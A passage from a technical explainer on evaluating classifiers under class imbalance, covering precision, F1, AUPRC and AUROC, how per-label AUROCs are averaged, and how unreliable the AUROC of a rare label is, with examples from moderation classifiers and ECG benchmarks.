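| 50% | 5,000 | 4,500 | 500 | 90% | 0.90 |
| 5% | 500 | 450 | 950 | 32% | 0.47 |
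| 1% | 100 | 90 | 990 | 8.3% | 0.15 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 999 | 0.9% | 0.02 |

The model separates positives from negatives equally well in every row. When 0.1% of examples are positive, there are 999 negatives for every positive, so a false positive rate of 10% produces about 100 false alarms per positive. To get back to 90% precision with the same recall, the model could raise only one false alarm on the 9,990 negatives, a false positive rate of about 0.0001.

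F1 scores from benchmarks with different numbers of classes are therefore hard to compare. A model with these two rates on every label would have a macro-F1 of 0.90 on a benchmark with two equal classes and 0.47 on one with 20, without being any worse at recognising each class.

The trivial baseline for F1 also changes with the fraction of positives, π. Always answering "yes" gives an F1 of 2π/(1 + π), which is 0.67 when half the examples are positive and 0.095 when 5% are. An F1 of 0.6 is therefore below this baseline on a balanced sub-task but far above it when 5% of the examples are positive.

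### The AUPRC of a random ranking

If a model's scores are random, the examples above any threshold are a random sample, and the expected share of positives among them is the prevalence, π. A random ranking therefore has an AUPRC of about π, while its AUROC is 0.5 at any prevalence. In a finite test set, its average precision is slightly higher than π. Baygin and colleagues calculated 0.512 at 50% prevalence and 0.011 at 1%, both with 100 positives.

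AUPRCs are hard to compare between labels because the random baseline differs. LionGuard's AUPRC was 0.827 for toxic comments and 0.507 for self-harm, but random scores would get about 0.07 for toxic comments and less than 0.01 for self-harm. The lower AUPRC therefore doesn't necessarily mean that LionGuard is worse at detecting self-harm. Comparing models on the same label is fine, because the baseline is the same for all of them. On self-harm, LionGuard's 0.507 can be compared with 0.488 for OpenAI's moderation service and 0.370 for Llama Guard.

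Averaging AUPRCs over labels has the same problem. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, showed that even the worst possible ranking, with every negative above every positive, gets some AUPRC for free:

minimum AUPRC = 1 + (1 − π) × ln(1 − π) ÷ π

The lowest possible AUPRC is 0.31 at a prevalence of 50% and 0.005 at 1%. Boyd and colleagues applied this minimum to IMDB, a film dataset on which researchers often report one average AUPRC over several yes/no tasks. About half the examples in the gender task were positive, against about 5% in the genre task. An AUPRC of 0.4 would be worse than random for gender and fairly good for genre, but it would contribute the same amount to the average in either task. One published model had 0.509 on gender, barely better than random, and 0.624 on genre.

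Boyd and colleagues suggest subtracting the minimum possible AUPRC and rescaling so that the worst ranking gets 0 and the best gets 1. This reduces the effect of prevalence but doesn't remove it. A random ranking still gets about 0.28 when half the examples are positive and close to 0 when 1% are. Richardson and colleagues tried subtracting the random baseline from the AUPRC, dividing by it, and rescaling the result. None of these made a model's result constant across prevalences, because how much prevalence changes the AUPRC depends on the shape of the model's curve.

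A better correction adjusts every point on the curve before taking the area. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) proposes replacing the test set's prevalence in the precision formula with a reference prevalence, such as 5%, at every threshold. ("Calibration" here means this adjustment, not calibrated probabilities.) The model in the table above would then have a precision of 32% in all four rows. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) proposes a similar fix for macro-averaged precision that gives every class the same prevalence. Both fixes assume the error rates would stay the same at the new prevalence.

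### What a balanced test set hides

Evaluators often remove negatives until half the examples are positive. This doesn't affect AUROC on average, but precision, F1 and AUPRC then reflect a class balance that the model's users may never encounter. If a model has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1, 90% of the messages it flags in a balanced test set are harmful. On a platform where one message in 1,000 is harmful, about 99% of the messages it flags are harmless.

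Rebalancing can also change which model looks better. Suppose a more cautious model has a true positive rate of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.01. On a balanced test set, its F1 is 0.75, against 0.90 for the other model. At a prevalence of 5%, its F1 is 0.67, against 0.47 for the other model, because false positives now matter more than missed positives. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025), a study of methods for predicting missing links in networks, warns that conclusions from a balanced test set may be wrong for this reason.

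Boyd and colleagues found something similar with a program that learns to predict which professor advises which student. The original data had 24 negatives for every positive. They trained the program on data with different ratios and tested each version both at its training ratio and on the original test set. The version trained on balanced data had an AUPRC of 0.851 on a balanced test set, far above the 0.363 that the version trained at the original ratio had on the original test set. But on the original test set, the version trained on balanced data had only 0.330, slightly below the other version.

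Even an imbalanced test set can have a larger share of positives than real data, which raises precision. Only a small minority of the 8.9 million comments that Foo and Khoo collected were unsafe, so they took half their dataset from threads about controversial topics or with offensive words. About 6% of the comments in the dataset were unsafe. At a threshold of 0.5, their classifier, LionGuard, had a precision of 0.63 and a recall of 0.81. If 1% of comments on a real forum were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, its precision would be about 0.2. Its actual precision might be higher, because comments from ordinary threads are probably easier to recognise as safe.

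Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured how badly this can go wrong, using a program that detects economic announcements from sudden moves in stock futures prices. They ran it on three sets of dates and checked the results against official records.

| Dates searched | Share with a real announcement | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled meetings of the US central bank | 100% | 1.000 |
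| First Fridays of the month | 82% | 0.910 |
| Business days 6 to 16 of the month | 10.5% | 0.183 |

Someone who tested the program only on the meetings and first Fridays would have expected a precision of about 0.955 on the business days. The formula gives 0.177, using the program's false positive rate of 0.361 and the prevalence and recall for the business days. The high false positive rate barely affected precision on the meetings and first Fridays because those dates included few negatives to flag.

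An evaluator with a balanced test set can use the formula to estimate precision at the natural prevalence, but needs many negatives to measure a small false positive rate. If a model raises no false alarms on 1,000 negatives, its true false positive rate could still plausibly be 0.3%, since a model with that rate has a 5% chance of making no errors on them. At a prevalence of 0.1% and a recall of 0.9, its precision would then be only 23%. It is therefore better to keep all the negatives.

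### The argument that AUROC looks too good

Many researchers conclude that AUROC is the wrong metric for imbalanced data. *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006), which they often cite, states that ROC curves can give "an overly optimistic view" of performance when one class is much larger. When there are many negatives, a large increase in false positives barely changes the false positive rate but lowers precision a lot.

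Davis and Goadrich also gave an example, with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, in which AUROC and AUPRC favor different models. Model I ranked more than half the positives very high and the rest much lower, which gave it an AUROC of 0.813 and an AUPRC of 0.514. Model II had a higher AUROC, 0.875, but an AUPRC of only 0.038 because its top-ranked examples were mostly negatives, so a moderator with time to read 20 messages would do better with model I.

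They also proved that if one model's ROC curve is at least as high as another's everywhere, its precision-recall curve on that test set is too. The areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves can therefore rank two models differently only when the models' curves cross, meaning that one model is better at the top of the ranking and the other further down.

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, simulated models on 1,000 positives with either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives. At the same point on both ROC curves, a model found 500 positives. With 1,000 negatives, it also produced 160 false positives, so about three quarters of its positive predictions were correct. With 10,000 negatives, it produced 1,600 false positives, so only about a quarter of its positive predictions were correct.

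They also retested programs that search for genes of small molecules called microRNAs, on 111 positives and 13,444 negatives. RNAmicro had the highest AUROC, 0.886, but an AUPRC of only 0.054, where random scores would get about 0.008. MiRFinder had the highest AUPRC, 0.106, with a lower AUROC of 0.772.

These examples show that a high AUROC can go with low precision, but not that imbalance inflates AUROC. Richardson and colleagues simulated three models of different quality at ratios of 1:1, 1:9 and 1:99, and each model's typical AUROC was the same at all three. Anyone who knows the prevalence can also calculate precision from the ROC curve. Saito and Rehmsmeier themselves blame the problem on "an intuitive but wrong interpretation of specificity", which is a mistake by the reader. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) similarly says there are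 "no grounds to call AUROC misleading".

The better argument against AUROC is that it weights the bottom of the ranking as heavily as the top. This matters when a platform can act on only a few messages, and it can matter on balanced data too.

### The argument that AUPRC is not better

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, describe exactly how the two metrics weigh errors. Set the threshold at the score of each positive in turn and measure the false positive rate there. Then:

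AUROC = 1 − average of (false positive rate)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of (false positive rate ÷ share of all examples flagged)

AUPRC weights false positives by dividing by the share of examples the model has flagged. That share is small near the top of the ranking, so a false positive there lowers AUPRC a lot. AUROC counts false positives equally wherever they are in the ranking.

Their second theorem puts this in terms of fixing mistakes, where a mistake is a negative ranked directly above a positive. Swapping the two always raises AUROC by the same amount, 1 ÷ (positives × negatives). The theorem says that AUPRC rises more when the mistake is higher in the ranking. Suppose a model ranks ten messages and the only positives are in second and sixth place:

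| Ranking | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Positives in places 2 and 6 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Fix the top mistake: places 1 and 6 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Fix the lower mistake: places 2 and 5 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

The theorem is too strong, though, because precision can rise further down the ranking. Suppose a model ranks nine negatives first, then 20 positives, then one more negative and one more positive. Swapping the last negative with the positive just below it raises average precision about twice as much as swapping the ninth negative with the positive just below it. Exceptions like this occur only when a model's top-ranked examples are mostly negatives, so the rule is still a good guide to how AUPRC behaves.

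The third theorem, on fairness, concerns a test set with two groups of people and a model whose probabilities are perfectly calibrated for the group with fewer positives. As the share of positives in that group approaches zero, the ranking mistake whose correction would raise AUPRC most will almost certainly be between two members of the other group. This is because members of the low-prevalence group mostly have low scores, where fixing a mistake raises AUPRC little. Choosing models by AUPRC can therefore favour the group in which positives are more common.

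McDermott and colleagues tested this on simulated data, with 5% positives in one group and 1% in the other. To optimise a metric, they repeatedly either fixed the mistake whose correction raised it most or chose the best of 15 random reshufflings of the scores. When they optimised AUPRC, the high-prevalence group improved much more, and with the reshufflings the other group's AUROC fell. When they optimised AUROC, both groups improved about equally. The exact size of the gap means little, because each group had 100 or 200 members, so the low-prevalence group had about one or two positives.

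They also trained models on four standard fairness datasets, comparing groups by sex and by race, for eight comparisons in total. They checked whether a high overall AUPRC went with a bigger advantage for the high-prevalence group than a high overall AUROC did. The results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences. The more the prevalences differed, the more AUPRC favoured the high-prevalence group, with a rank correlation of 0.905 across the eight comparisons. The effect was mild, perhaps because the prevalences differed much less than in the simulation.

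This result concerns a single AUPRC computed over several groups, so it doesn't apply to per-label AUPRCs. Something similar could happen if an evaluator pooled all labels into one AUPRC, because the common labels would probably have most of the high scores.

McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC for comparing models without a particular use in mind, for uses where misses are harmful, such as cancer screening, and for dividing scarce resources fairly between groups. They recommend AUPRC when false positives are expensive and fairness between groups isn't a concern, such as when choosing which molecules to test in the lab. They searched over 1.5 million papers and found 424 claiming that AUPRC is better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 gave no source and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. The most commonly cited paper was by Davis and Goadrich, who argued for precision-recall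 curves but not for the area under them.

Richardson and colleagues agree with McDermott and colleagues that the claim is a misunderstanding, but it is still common. *VAE-Inf* (2026), a paper on classifying rare cases, says that AUROC can mislead under severe imbalance and cites Saito and Rehmsmeier. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) raises a different objection. In 100 runs of random predictions at each class ratio, AUROC stayed centred on 0.5 but varied more than the other metrics and could reach about 0.75 by chance. This is probably because the smaller class had very few examples, not because of the ratio itself.

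For users who care mostly about the top of the ranking, Richardson and colleagues recommend a partial AUROC, which covers only the part of the ROC curve with a false positive rate below 0.1. They rescale it so that random scores still get 0.5. On the antibody task, a leading model beat a simple baseline by only 0.02 on the full AUROC (0.89 against 0.87) but by 0.07 on the partial one. Unlike AUPRC, the partial AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence. But a limit of 0.1 is too loose for very rare labels. At a prevalence of 0.1% and a false positive rate of 0.1, precision is at most 1%, even if the model catches every positive. With a limit of 0.001, precision at the limit could reach 50%.

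## What does an average of per-label AUROCs measure?

A benchmark with seven classes gives seven one-vs-rest AUROCs, which most papers combine into a single number. Evaluators do this in several ways, and the results can differ by 0.4 for the same scores.

### Macro, weighted and micro averages

Suppose a benchmark has *K* labels, label *k* has *P*ₖ positives, and *P* is the total number of positives over all labels. The three standard averages are:

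macro average = (AUROC₁ + AUROC₂ + … + AUROC_K) ÷ *K*

weighted average = (*P*₁ ÷ *P*) × AUROC₁ + (*P*₂ ÷ *P*) × AUROC₂ + … + (*P*_K ÷ *P*) × AUROC_K

micro average = the AUROC of every cell in the label table, treated as one long list

The iris test set has 75 flowers and three species, so its micro average is an ordinary AUROC on 225 scores, 75 for positives and 150 for negatives.

All three are the chance that a positive outscores a negative. They differ in how one draws the pair:

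- For the macro average, pick a label at random, then a random positive and a random negative for that label.
- For the weighted average, pick a random positive from the whole label table, then a random negative for the same label. Common labels come up more often.
- For the micro average, pick a random positive and a random negative from anywhere in the table. The two scores may belong to different labels.

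The choice between macro and weighted averaging determines how much a rare label counts. In Llama Guard's dataset, self-harm has 89 of the 13,997 prompts. If a model's AUROC for self-harm fell from 0.95 to 0.60, the macro average over the seven classes would fall by 0.05 and the weighted average by 0.002.

"Micro average" means something different for F1 than for AUROC. Micro F1 pools the counts of correct and incorrect decisions, while micro AUROC pools scores. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) points out that when each example has one correct class and the model picks one, micro precision, recall and F1 all equal accuracy. Every wrong pick is a false positive for one class and a false negative for another. In the guide's example, a classifier gets 80 of 100 cases right, so its micro recall is 80%, while its macro recall is 74.4% because one class has a recall of 50%. Micro AUROC,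 by contrast, can be far from accuracy.

### Pooling compares scores across labels

Here is an invented model that scores messages for three equally common classes:

| True class | Drugs score | Guns score | Violence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Guns | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Violence | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

As in the earlier table, where guns had the top score in every row, all three AUROCs and their macro average are 1.00, but picking the top-scoring class is right only a third of the time.

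The micro average is 0.78. Pooling gives three positives (0.9, 0.3 and 0.2) and six negatives (0.8 twice, 0.1 twice and 0.05 twice), which make 18 positive-negative pairs. The positive at 0.9 is above all six negatives, and the other two positives are each above four, so 14 of the 18 pairs are in the right order.

Six of those 18 pairs compare scores for the same label, and all six are ranked correctly. The other 12 compare a positive for one label with a negative for another, and eight of them are ranked correctly. With *K* equally common classes, 1/*K* of the pairs compare scores for the same label, so on a seven-class benchmark of this kind, 86% of the pairs in the micro average compare scores across labels.

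These comparisons test whether a score means the same thing for every label, which matters if a platform plans to use one threshold for all of them. Scikit-learn draws the micro-average ROC curve by adding up the true and false positives of all labels, so each point on it corresponds to one shared threshold. Its macro-average curve averages the labels' true positive rates at each false positive rate, so reaching a point on it usually requires a different threshold for each label. In the example, no single threshold would classify everything correctly, but separate thresholds of 0.85 for drugs, 0.2 for guns and 0.15 for violence would.

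Language models often produce scores that aren't comparable across labels, especially when each label has its own prompt. One question's wording may draw more "yes" answers than another's. In an extreme case, Kumar's diffusion model answered "yes" to nearly everything in the first slot of a joint prompt. Adding a constant to all of one label's scores leaves the macro average unchanged but can change the micro average. A macro average well above the micro average therefore suggests that the labels need separate thresholds, but doesn't prove it, because the micro average also depends on how common each label is.

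### A model that knows only which labels are common

Suppose 90% of messages have label A and 10% have label B, and a model gives every message a score of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. Within each label all scores are tied, so both AUROCs are 0.50, and so are the macro and weighted averages. The micro average is 0.90.

With 100 messages, the label table has 90 positives and 10 negatives for A, and 10 positives and 90 negatives for B:

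| Positives from | Negatives from | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 900 | 450 (all tied) |
| B | B | 900 | 450 (all tied) |
| A | B | 8,100 | 8,100 (all right) |
| B | A | 100 | 0 (all wrong) |

The total is 9,000 out of 10,000, a micro average of 0.90. Nearly all of that credit comes from scoring A, the more common label, above B. If the model gave 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B, it would be just as bad at recognising the labels, but its micro average would be 0.10.

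This happens with real models. In *Error Understanding in Program Code*, Amin, Watanobe and colleagues (2026) trained 32 models to identify which of 11 kinds of error a student's Python program contains. The labels were very uneven, with 45,888 of the 82,774 programs having an input or output error and 454 having an error in a function definition. Three of the models had macro and weighted averages of exactly 0.5000, so they almost certainly gave every program the same scores, yet their micro averages were between 0.77 and 0.79. Amin and colleagues recognised that training had collapsed, but a reader who saw only the micro average could have mistaken these for mediocre models that had learned something.

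The micro average was higher than the macro average for all 32 models, and it showed smaller differences between them. The best model had a macro average of 0.94 and a micro average of 0.96. It scored about 0.44 above the collapsed models on the macro average, but less than 0.2 above them on the micro average.

The scikit-learn tutorial says that micro-averaging is preferable when classes are highly imbalanced, but later warns that the majority class can dominate the result. The warning is the better guide when the goal is to find out whether a model recognises each label. Micro-averaging makes sense when the task requires knowing the base rates, as when a system has to send its most confident label assignments to a reviewer, whatever the label.

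### Weighting by prevalence

The weighted average avoids comparisons across labels, since each AUROC comes from one column. Provost and Domingos used it in 2001 to evaluate decision trees that estimate probabilities. *ROC Graphs* (Fawcett, 2003), a tutorial for data-mining researchers, describes their method. They drew a one-vs-rest ROC curve for each class, measured the area under it, and summed the areas, weighting each by the class's share of the data. In a multi-class benchmark this is the same as weighting by support, because every example is a positive for exactly one class.

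Fawcett sees an advantage in being able to plot and inspect the curves behind the weighted average. The disadvantage is that the average depends on the class shares in two ways, because they set both the weights and the mix of negatives for each one-vs-rest AUROC.

A one-vs-rest AUROC does not depend on the ratio of positives to negatives, but it does depend on which classes make up the negatives. *VL-OrdinalFormer* (2026), which grades osteoarthritis in knee images, reports a macro average of one-vs-rest AUROCs and says that it measures separability "independent of class imbalance". However, the AUROC for a severe grade will be higher if most of the negatives are healthy knees than if most are knees one grade below.

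Comparing the weighted and macro averages can show whether common labels are harder to rank than rare ones. In Amin and colleagues' study, the weighted AUROC was below the macro AUROC for 27 of the 28 models that hadn't collapsed, and equal to it for the other, so the common errors were slightly harder to rank than the rare ones. The common errors looked easier by F1. The model with the best F1 scored 0.82 weighted and 0.76 macro, as one would expect if rare labels have low precision mainly because they are rare.

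### Why Hand and Till compare two classes at a time

Hand and Till wanted a multi-class measure that doesn't depend on class sizes. They start with pairs of classes. Let A(*i*|*j*) be the chance that a random member of class *i* has a higher score for class *i* than a random member of class *j* does. Their measure, M, is built in two steps:

A(*i*, *j*) = (A(*i*|*j*) + A(*j*|*i*)) ÷ 2

M = 2 ÷ (*K*(*K* − 1)) × sum of A(*i*, *j*) over all pairs of classes

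The first step is necessary because either label's score could separate a pair. For example, both the drugs score and the guns score could tell drug messages from gun messages, but one may work better than the other. The second step is a plain average over the *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs.

M is the chance of a correct ranking when we pick two classes at random, pick one of their two scores at random, and use that score to compare a random member of each class.

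Hand and Till contrast this with the error rate, for which a classifier assigns each example to the class with the highest estimated probability. That choice depends on the assumed class sizes, and the sizes in actual use are often unknown. Comparing two classes at a time avoids this problem. It also reveals structure that an overall error rate hides. For example, a diagnostic rule might often pick the wrong disease but reliably identify the right group of diseases, which could still be very useful to a doctor.

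The macro average of one-vs-rest AUROCs equals M when all classes are the same size. Each one-vs-rest AUROC is an average of the values A(*i*|*j*), weighted by the sizes of the other classes, so equal class sizes give equal weights. Scikit-learn's tutorial reports 0.78 for both measures on the iris data, where the classes are the same size.

They can differ a lot when the classes are unequal in size. Suppose a test set has 80 safe messages, 10 about drugs and 10 about guns. Model 1 confuses drugs with guns, so its A values are 0.60 for that pair and 0.95 for all the others. Model 2 confuses drugs with safe messages instead, so its A values are 0.60 for that pair and 0.95 for all the others.

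| Average | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| M | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Macro average, one-vs-rest | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Weighted average, one-vs-rest | 0.94 | 0.78 |

M is 0.83 for both models because each confuses one pair of classes out of three. M doesn't depend on the mix of classes, so it is better for comparing results from test sets with different mixes. But a platform whose traffic is mostly harmless would have good reason to prefer model 1, and the one-vs-rest averages reflect that. If the three classes were equally common, all six numbers would be 0.83.

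M shares a weakness with the macro average because both compare scores only within a column. In the earlier example with mismatched scales, M is 1.00, although picking the class with the highest score is right a third of the time.

### More classes can mean a higher average

Hand and Till also worked out what happens to M as the number of classes grows. They assumed that the scores in each class follow a normal distribution with the same spread, and that the class means lie at equal distances along a line. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and μ is the distance between neighbouring means in standard deviations, then a pair of classes *k* steps apart has an AUROC of Φ(*k*μ/√2). There are *K* − *k* such pairs, so:

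M = 2 ÷ (*K*(*K* − 1)) × sum of (*K* − *k*) × Φ(*k*μ/√2), for *k* from 1 to *K* − 1

They give a similar formula for the share of examples that the best possible classifier gets right when the classes are equally common. With neighbouring means one standard deviation apart, the two formulas give:

| Classes | M | Share classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
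| 5 | 0.88 | 0.51 |

Neighbouring classes are equally hard to separate in every row. M rises because each extra class at the end of the line adds mostly distant pairs, which are easy to separate. With five classes, only four of the ten pairs are neighbours, and the AUROC between the two end classes is 0.998. The macro average of one-vs-rest AUROCs rises in the same way, since the classes are the same size. The share of correct answers falls because there are more neighbouring classes to confuse.

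Averages from a benchmark with 14 harm categories and one with four aren't comparable, even though the baseline for random scores is 0.5 on both. Adding classes can raise or lower the average. If a model has an AUROC of 0.95 on every pair of three classes, the pairwise average M is 0.95. Splitting one of the classes into two that the model can't tell apart gives six pairs, one of which has an AUROC of 0.50, and M falls to 0.875. Adding categories from different subjects tends to raise the average, and adding finer distinctions within one subject tends to lower it.

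Hand and Till ranked three standard methods (logistic regression, a nearest-neighbour rule and a decision tree) by M and by accuracy on eight datasets with two to ten classes. The two rankings differed on four of the datasets. On a dataset of car evaluations, logistic regression was the best of the three by accuracy and the worst by M.

### What one number leaves out

Many different sets of per-label AUROCs have the same mean. Here are three invented models with a macro average of 0.90 over Llama Guard's six harm categories:

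| Model | Violence | Sexual | Criminal planning | Guns | Substances | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Y | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.45 |
| Z | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Model Y is excellent on five categories and worse than random on self-harm. Model Z has the same problem with criminal planning. Weighting each category by its number of harmful prompts gives an average of 0.98 for Y and 0.68 for Z, because criminal planning has 3,915 harmful prompts and self-harm has 89. Reporting the weighted and unweighted averages together would distinguish these models, but readers still couldn't tell which label each model did badly on. An average can hide even more in a multi-class task. Fawcett counts *K*² − *K* possible kinds of error, one for each way of mistaking one class for another, which is 42 for the seven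 classes in Llama Guard's dataset.

The sub-tasks share their examples, so an evaluator cannot estimate the uncertainty of the average AUROC by dividing the standard deviation of the *K* per-label values by √*K*, as one would for *K* independent experiments. With two classes, for example, the two AUROCs can be identical, and this formula then gives an uncertainty of zero even for a test set of ten examples.

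The same problem affects M. Hand and Till say that a formula for its standard deviation is difficult to derive because its terms are related, and they recommend the bootstrap instead. The evaluator draws examples at random from the test set, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original, then computes M on it. They repeat this many times and use the spread of the results to estimate M's standard deviation. Drawing whole examples, with all their scores, preserves the links between the sub-tasks. The same procedure works for macro, weighted and micro averages, and for multi-label data.

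### The same name for different calculations

Papers from 2026 use "macro AUROC" and similar names for both one-vs-rest and one-vs-one averages. *Beyond the Final Actor* (2026), on detecting text that language models wrote or edited, defines macro AUROC as the mean of four one-vs-rest AUROCs. *TabPFN-MT* (2026), on a model that predicts several columns of a data table at once, uses a macro average over pairs of classes, citing Hand and Till. It then averages the results over the columns, leaving out any where the metric is undefined. This second average weights columns equally, so the single AUROC from a two-class column counts as much as the mean over 45 pairs from a ten-class column.

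Two papers on sleep staging show how this can mislead. In both, a model sorts 30-second recordings into five stages of sleep and wakefulness. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2026) report AUROCs of 94.1% and 92.9% on two datasets for their brain-signal model, METIS. Kan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PAMF*, report 0.981 on a third. Both results sections call the metric AUROC, but the methods section of the METIS paper describes an average over pairs of stages, while an appendix to *PAMF* defines a one-vs-rest average.

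The second model may well be better at its task, since it trained on labelled recordings from the dataset, while Chen and colleagues' model had no training examples from either of their datasets. But we can't tell from the figures how much of the gap comes from the models, the datasets or the averaging. In the 80/10/10 example, changing the average alone moved one model's score from 0.83 to 0.92. Sleep stages aren't equally common either, so the choice of average probably matters here too. Converting one kind of average into the other requires A(*i*|*j*) for every ordered pair of stages and the number of recordings in each stage.

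Chen and colleagues also give an average of 75.5% over 12 datasets. Some are binary tasks with an ordinary AUROC, and the two sleep datasets have five classes. If Hand and Till's result applies, the sleep datasets have an advantage in that average, because distant stages such as deep sleep and wakefulness are easy to tell apart.

Papers differ on ties as well. *Towards Understanding Generalization of Macro-AUC in Multi-label Learning* (Wu, Li and Yin, 2023) defines the macro average with a formula that counts a pair only if the positive scores strictly higher, so ties get no credit. The paper avoids the other common version, which gives ties full credit, because a model that scored everything zero would then get a perfect result. It adds that the two versions are nearly the same in practice. That is reasonable for classifiers whose scores have many decimals, but not for language models that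 state "95%" for half of their answers. The earlier model that answered "yes" to 90% of positives and 60% of negatives had an AUROC of 0.65 from one answer per message, with half credit for ties. It would be 0.36 with no credit and 0.94 with full credit.

Kan and colleagues also print the strict formula, which gives no credit for ties. Standard software such as scikit-learn gives ties half credit, so an evaluator who implements a paper's printed formula can get a lower AUROC than the paper reports from the same scores.

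## How reliable is the AUROC of a rare label, and how does it move the average?

A macro average gives a label with three positives the same weight as a label with 3,000. If an evaluator collected a different set of three positives for the first label, its AUROC could easily change by 0.2, and the average would change too.

### The standard error of an AUROC

AUROC is the average, over the positives, of the share of negatives that each positive outscores. If three positives outscore 98%, 92% and 65% of the negatives, the AUROC is 0.85. If the third had outscored only 30%, the AUROC would be 0.73. An AUROC based on three positives is therefore unreliable, however many negatives there are.

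Hanley and McNeil published the usual approximation for this uncertainty in 1982. It gives the standard error, which is the typical size of the error that comes from having one particular set of test examples and not another. With *A* for the AUROC, *P* for the number of positives and *N* for the number of negatives:

(standard error)² = (*A*(1 − *A*) + (*P* − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*N* − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)) ÷ (*P* × *N*)

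*Q*₁ is the chance that two random positives both outscore the same random negative, and Hanley and McNeil approximate it as *A* ÷ (2 − *A*). *Q*₂ is the chance that one random positive outscores both of two random negatives, which is approximately 2*A*² ÷ (1 + *A*).

For an AUROC of 0.85, *A*² is 0.7225, *Q*₁ is 0.739 and *Q*₂ is 0.781. With 3 positives and 1,000 negatives, the three terms in the numerator are 0.13, 0.03 and 58.52. Dividing their sum by 3,000 gives 0.0196, and the square root of that is the standard error, 0.14. With 100 positives and the same 1,000 negatives, the numerator is 60.30 and the standard error is 0.025.

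| Positives (with 1,000 negatives) | Standard error at an AUROC of 0.85 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.077 |
| 30 | 0.044 |
| 100 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 |

Almost all of the numerator comes from the third term, which grows with the number of negatives about as fast as the denominator does, so adding negatives barely lowers the standard error. With 3 positives, going from 1,000 negatives to 10,000 lowers it from 0.1399 to 0.1398. Halving the standard error takes four times as many positives.

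A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the estimate. With 100 positives, that is 0.80 to 0.90. With 3 positives, it would be 0.57 to 1.13, but an AUROC can't exceed 1, so the formula is only a rough guide for labels this rare. The standard error is also smaller for better models. At an AUROC of 0.95, it is 0.09 with 3 positives.

In a benchmark with 19 labels, an error of two standard errors in the AUROC of a label with 3 positives moves the macro average by 0.28 ÷ 19, or about 0.015. If the other 18 labels have 100 positives each and the errors are independent, the macro average has a standard error of 0.009, and the rare label accounts for almost two thirds of the variance. Without the rare label, the standard error would be 0.006.

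Moderation data easily falls in this range. The data behind the first LionGuard model had about 83 self-harm comments. A test set with a fifth of the data would have about 17 of them, giving a standard error of about 0.06 at an AUROC of 0.85.

### How four rare labels changed the leader

*Position* (Berger, Prakah-Asante and colleagues, ICML 2026) shows how this affects a real benchmark for encoders of electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. An encoder turns each recording into a list of numbers, and a small classifier for each diagnosis turns that list into a score. The paper doesn't test language models, but AUROC uses only scores and labels, so the same arithmetic applies to them. Language models can add further uncertainty because their sampled answers change from run to run.

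Berger and colleagues surveyed 28 papers on ECG encoders published between 2019 and 2025. Of these, 89% used macro AUROC as their main metric, 36% gave no results for individual diagnoses, and 43% gave no confidence intervals for their main results. Yet the most popular dataset, PTB-XL, has 13 labels with fewer than 10 positives in its standard test set.

They then tested five published encoders (CLOCS, KED, HeartLang, MERL and D-BETA), all trained on the same 800,035 ECGs, and a sixth with random weights and no training at all. They froze each encoder and fitted one logistic regression per label. One of the PTB-XL tasks, called FORM, has 19 labels for the shape of the heart's waves, and four of these have only 1, 3, 3 and 6 positives in the test set. This is the macro AUROC with and without those four labels, with 95% confidence intervals:

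| Encoder | All 19 labels | Without the four rarest |
|---|---|---|
| MERL | 0.853 (0.839–0.866) | 0.847 (0.833–0.860) |
| KED | 0.851 (0.827–0.875) | 0.862 (0.846–0.876) |
| D-BETA | 0.845 (0.821–0.868) | 0.855 (0.841–0.868) |
| Random weights | 0.756 (0.734–0.780) | 0.754 (0.733–0.774) |
| CLOCS | 0.715 (0.687–0.741) | 0.710 (0.690–0.731) |
| HeartLang | 0.707 (0.679–0.736) | 0.723 (0.699–0.745) |

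Removing the rare labels moves MERL from first place to third, puts KED in first, and moves HeartLang ahead of CLOCS. The top three have overlapping intervals in both columns, so the test set doesn't really show which of them is best, and MERL's original lead is not good evidence that it is.

A single label can explain the switch. For non-specific ST elevation, a change in one part of the heartbeat's trace, MERL had an AUROC of 0.92 and KED had 0.59. Averaged over 19 labels, that gap of 0.33 adds 0.017 to MERL's lead, which was only 0.002 overall. The label has three positives, so three recordings put MERL ahead. If every FORM label had an AUROC of 0.85, the four rarest would account for about 80% of the variance of the average, according to Hanley and McNeil's formula and assuming the labels are independent.

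### When the confidence interval is too narrow

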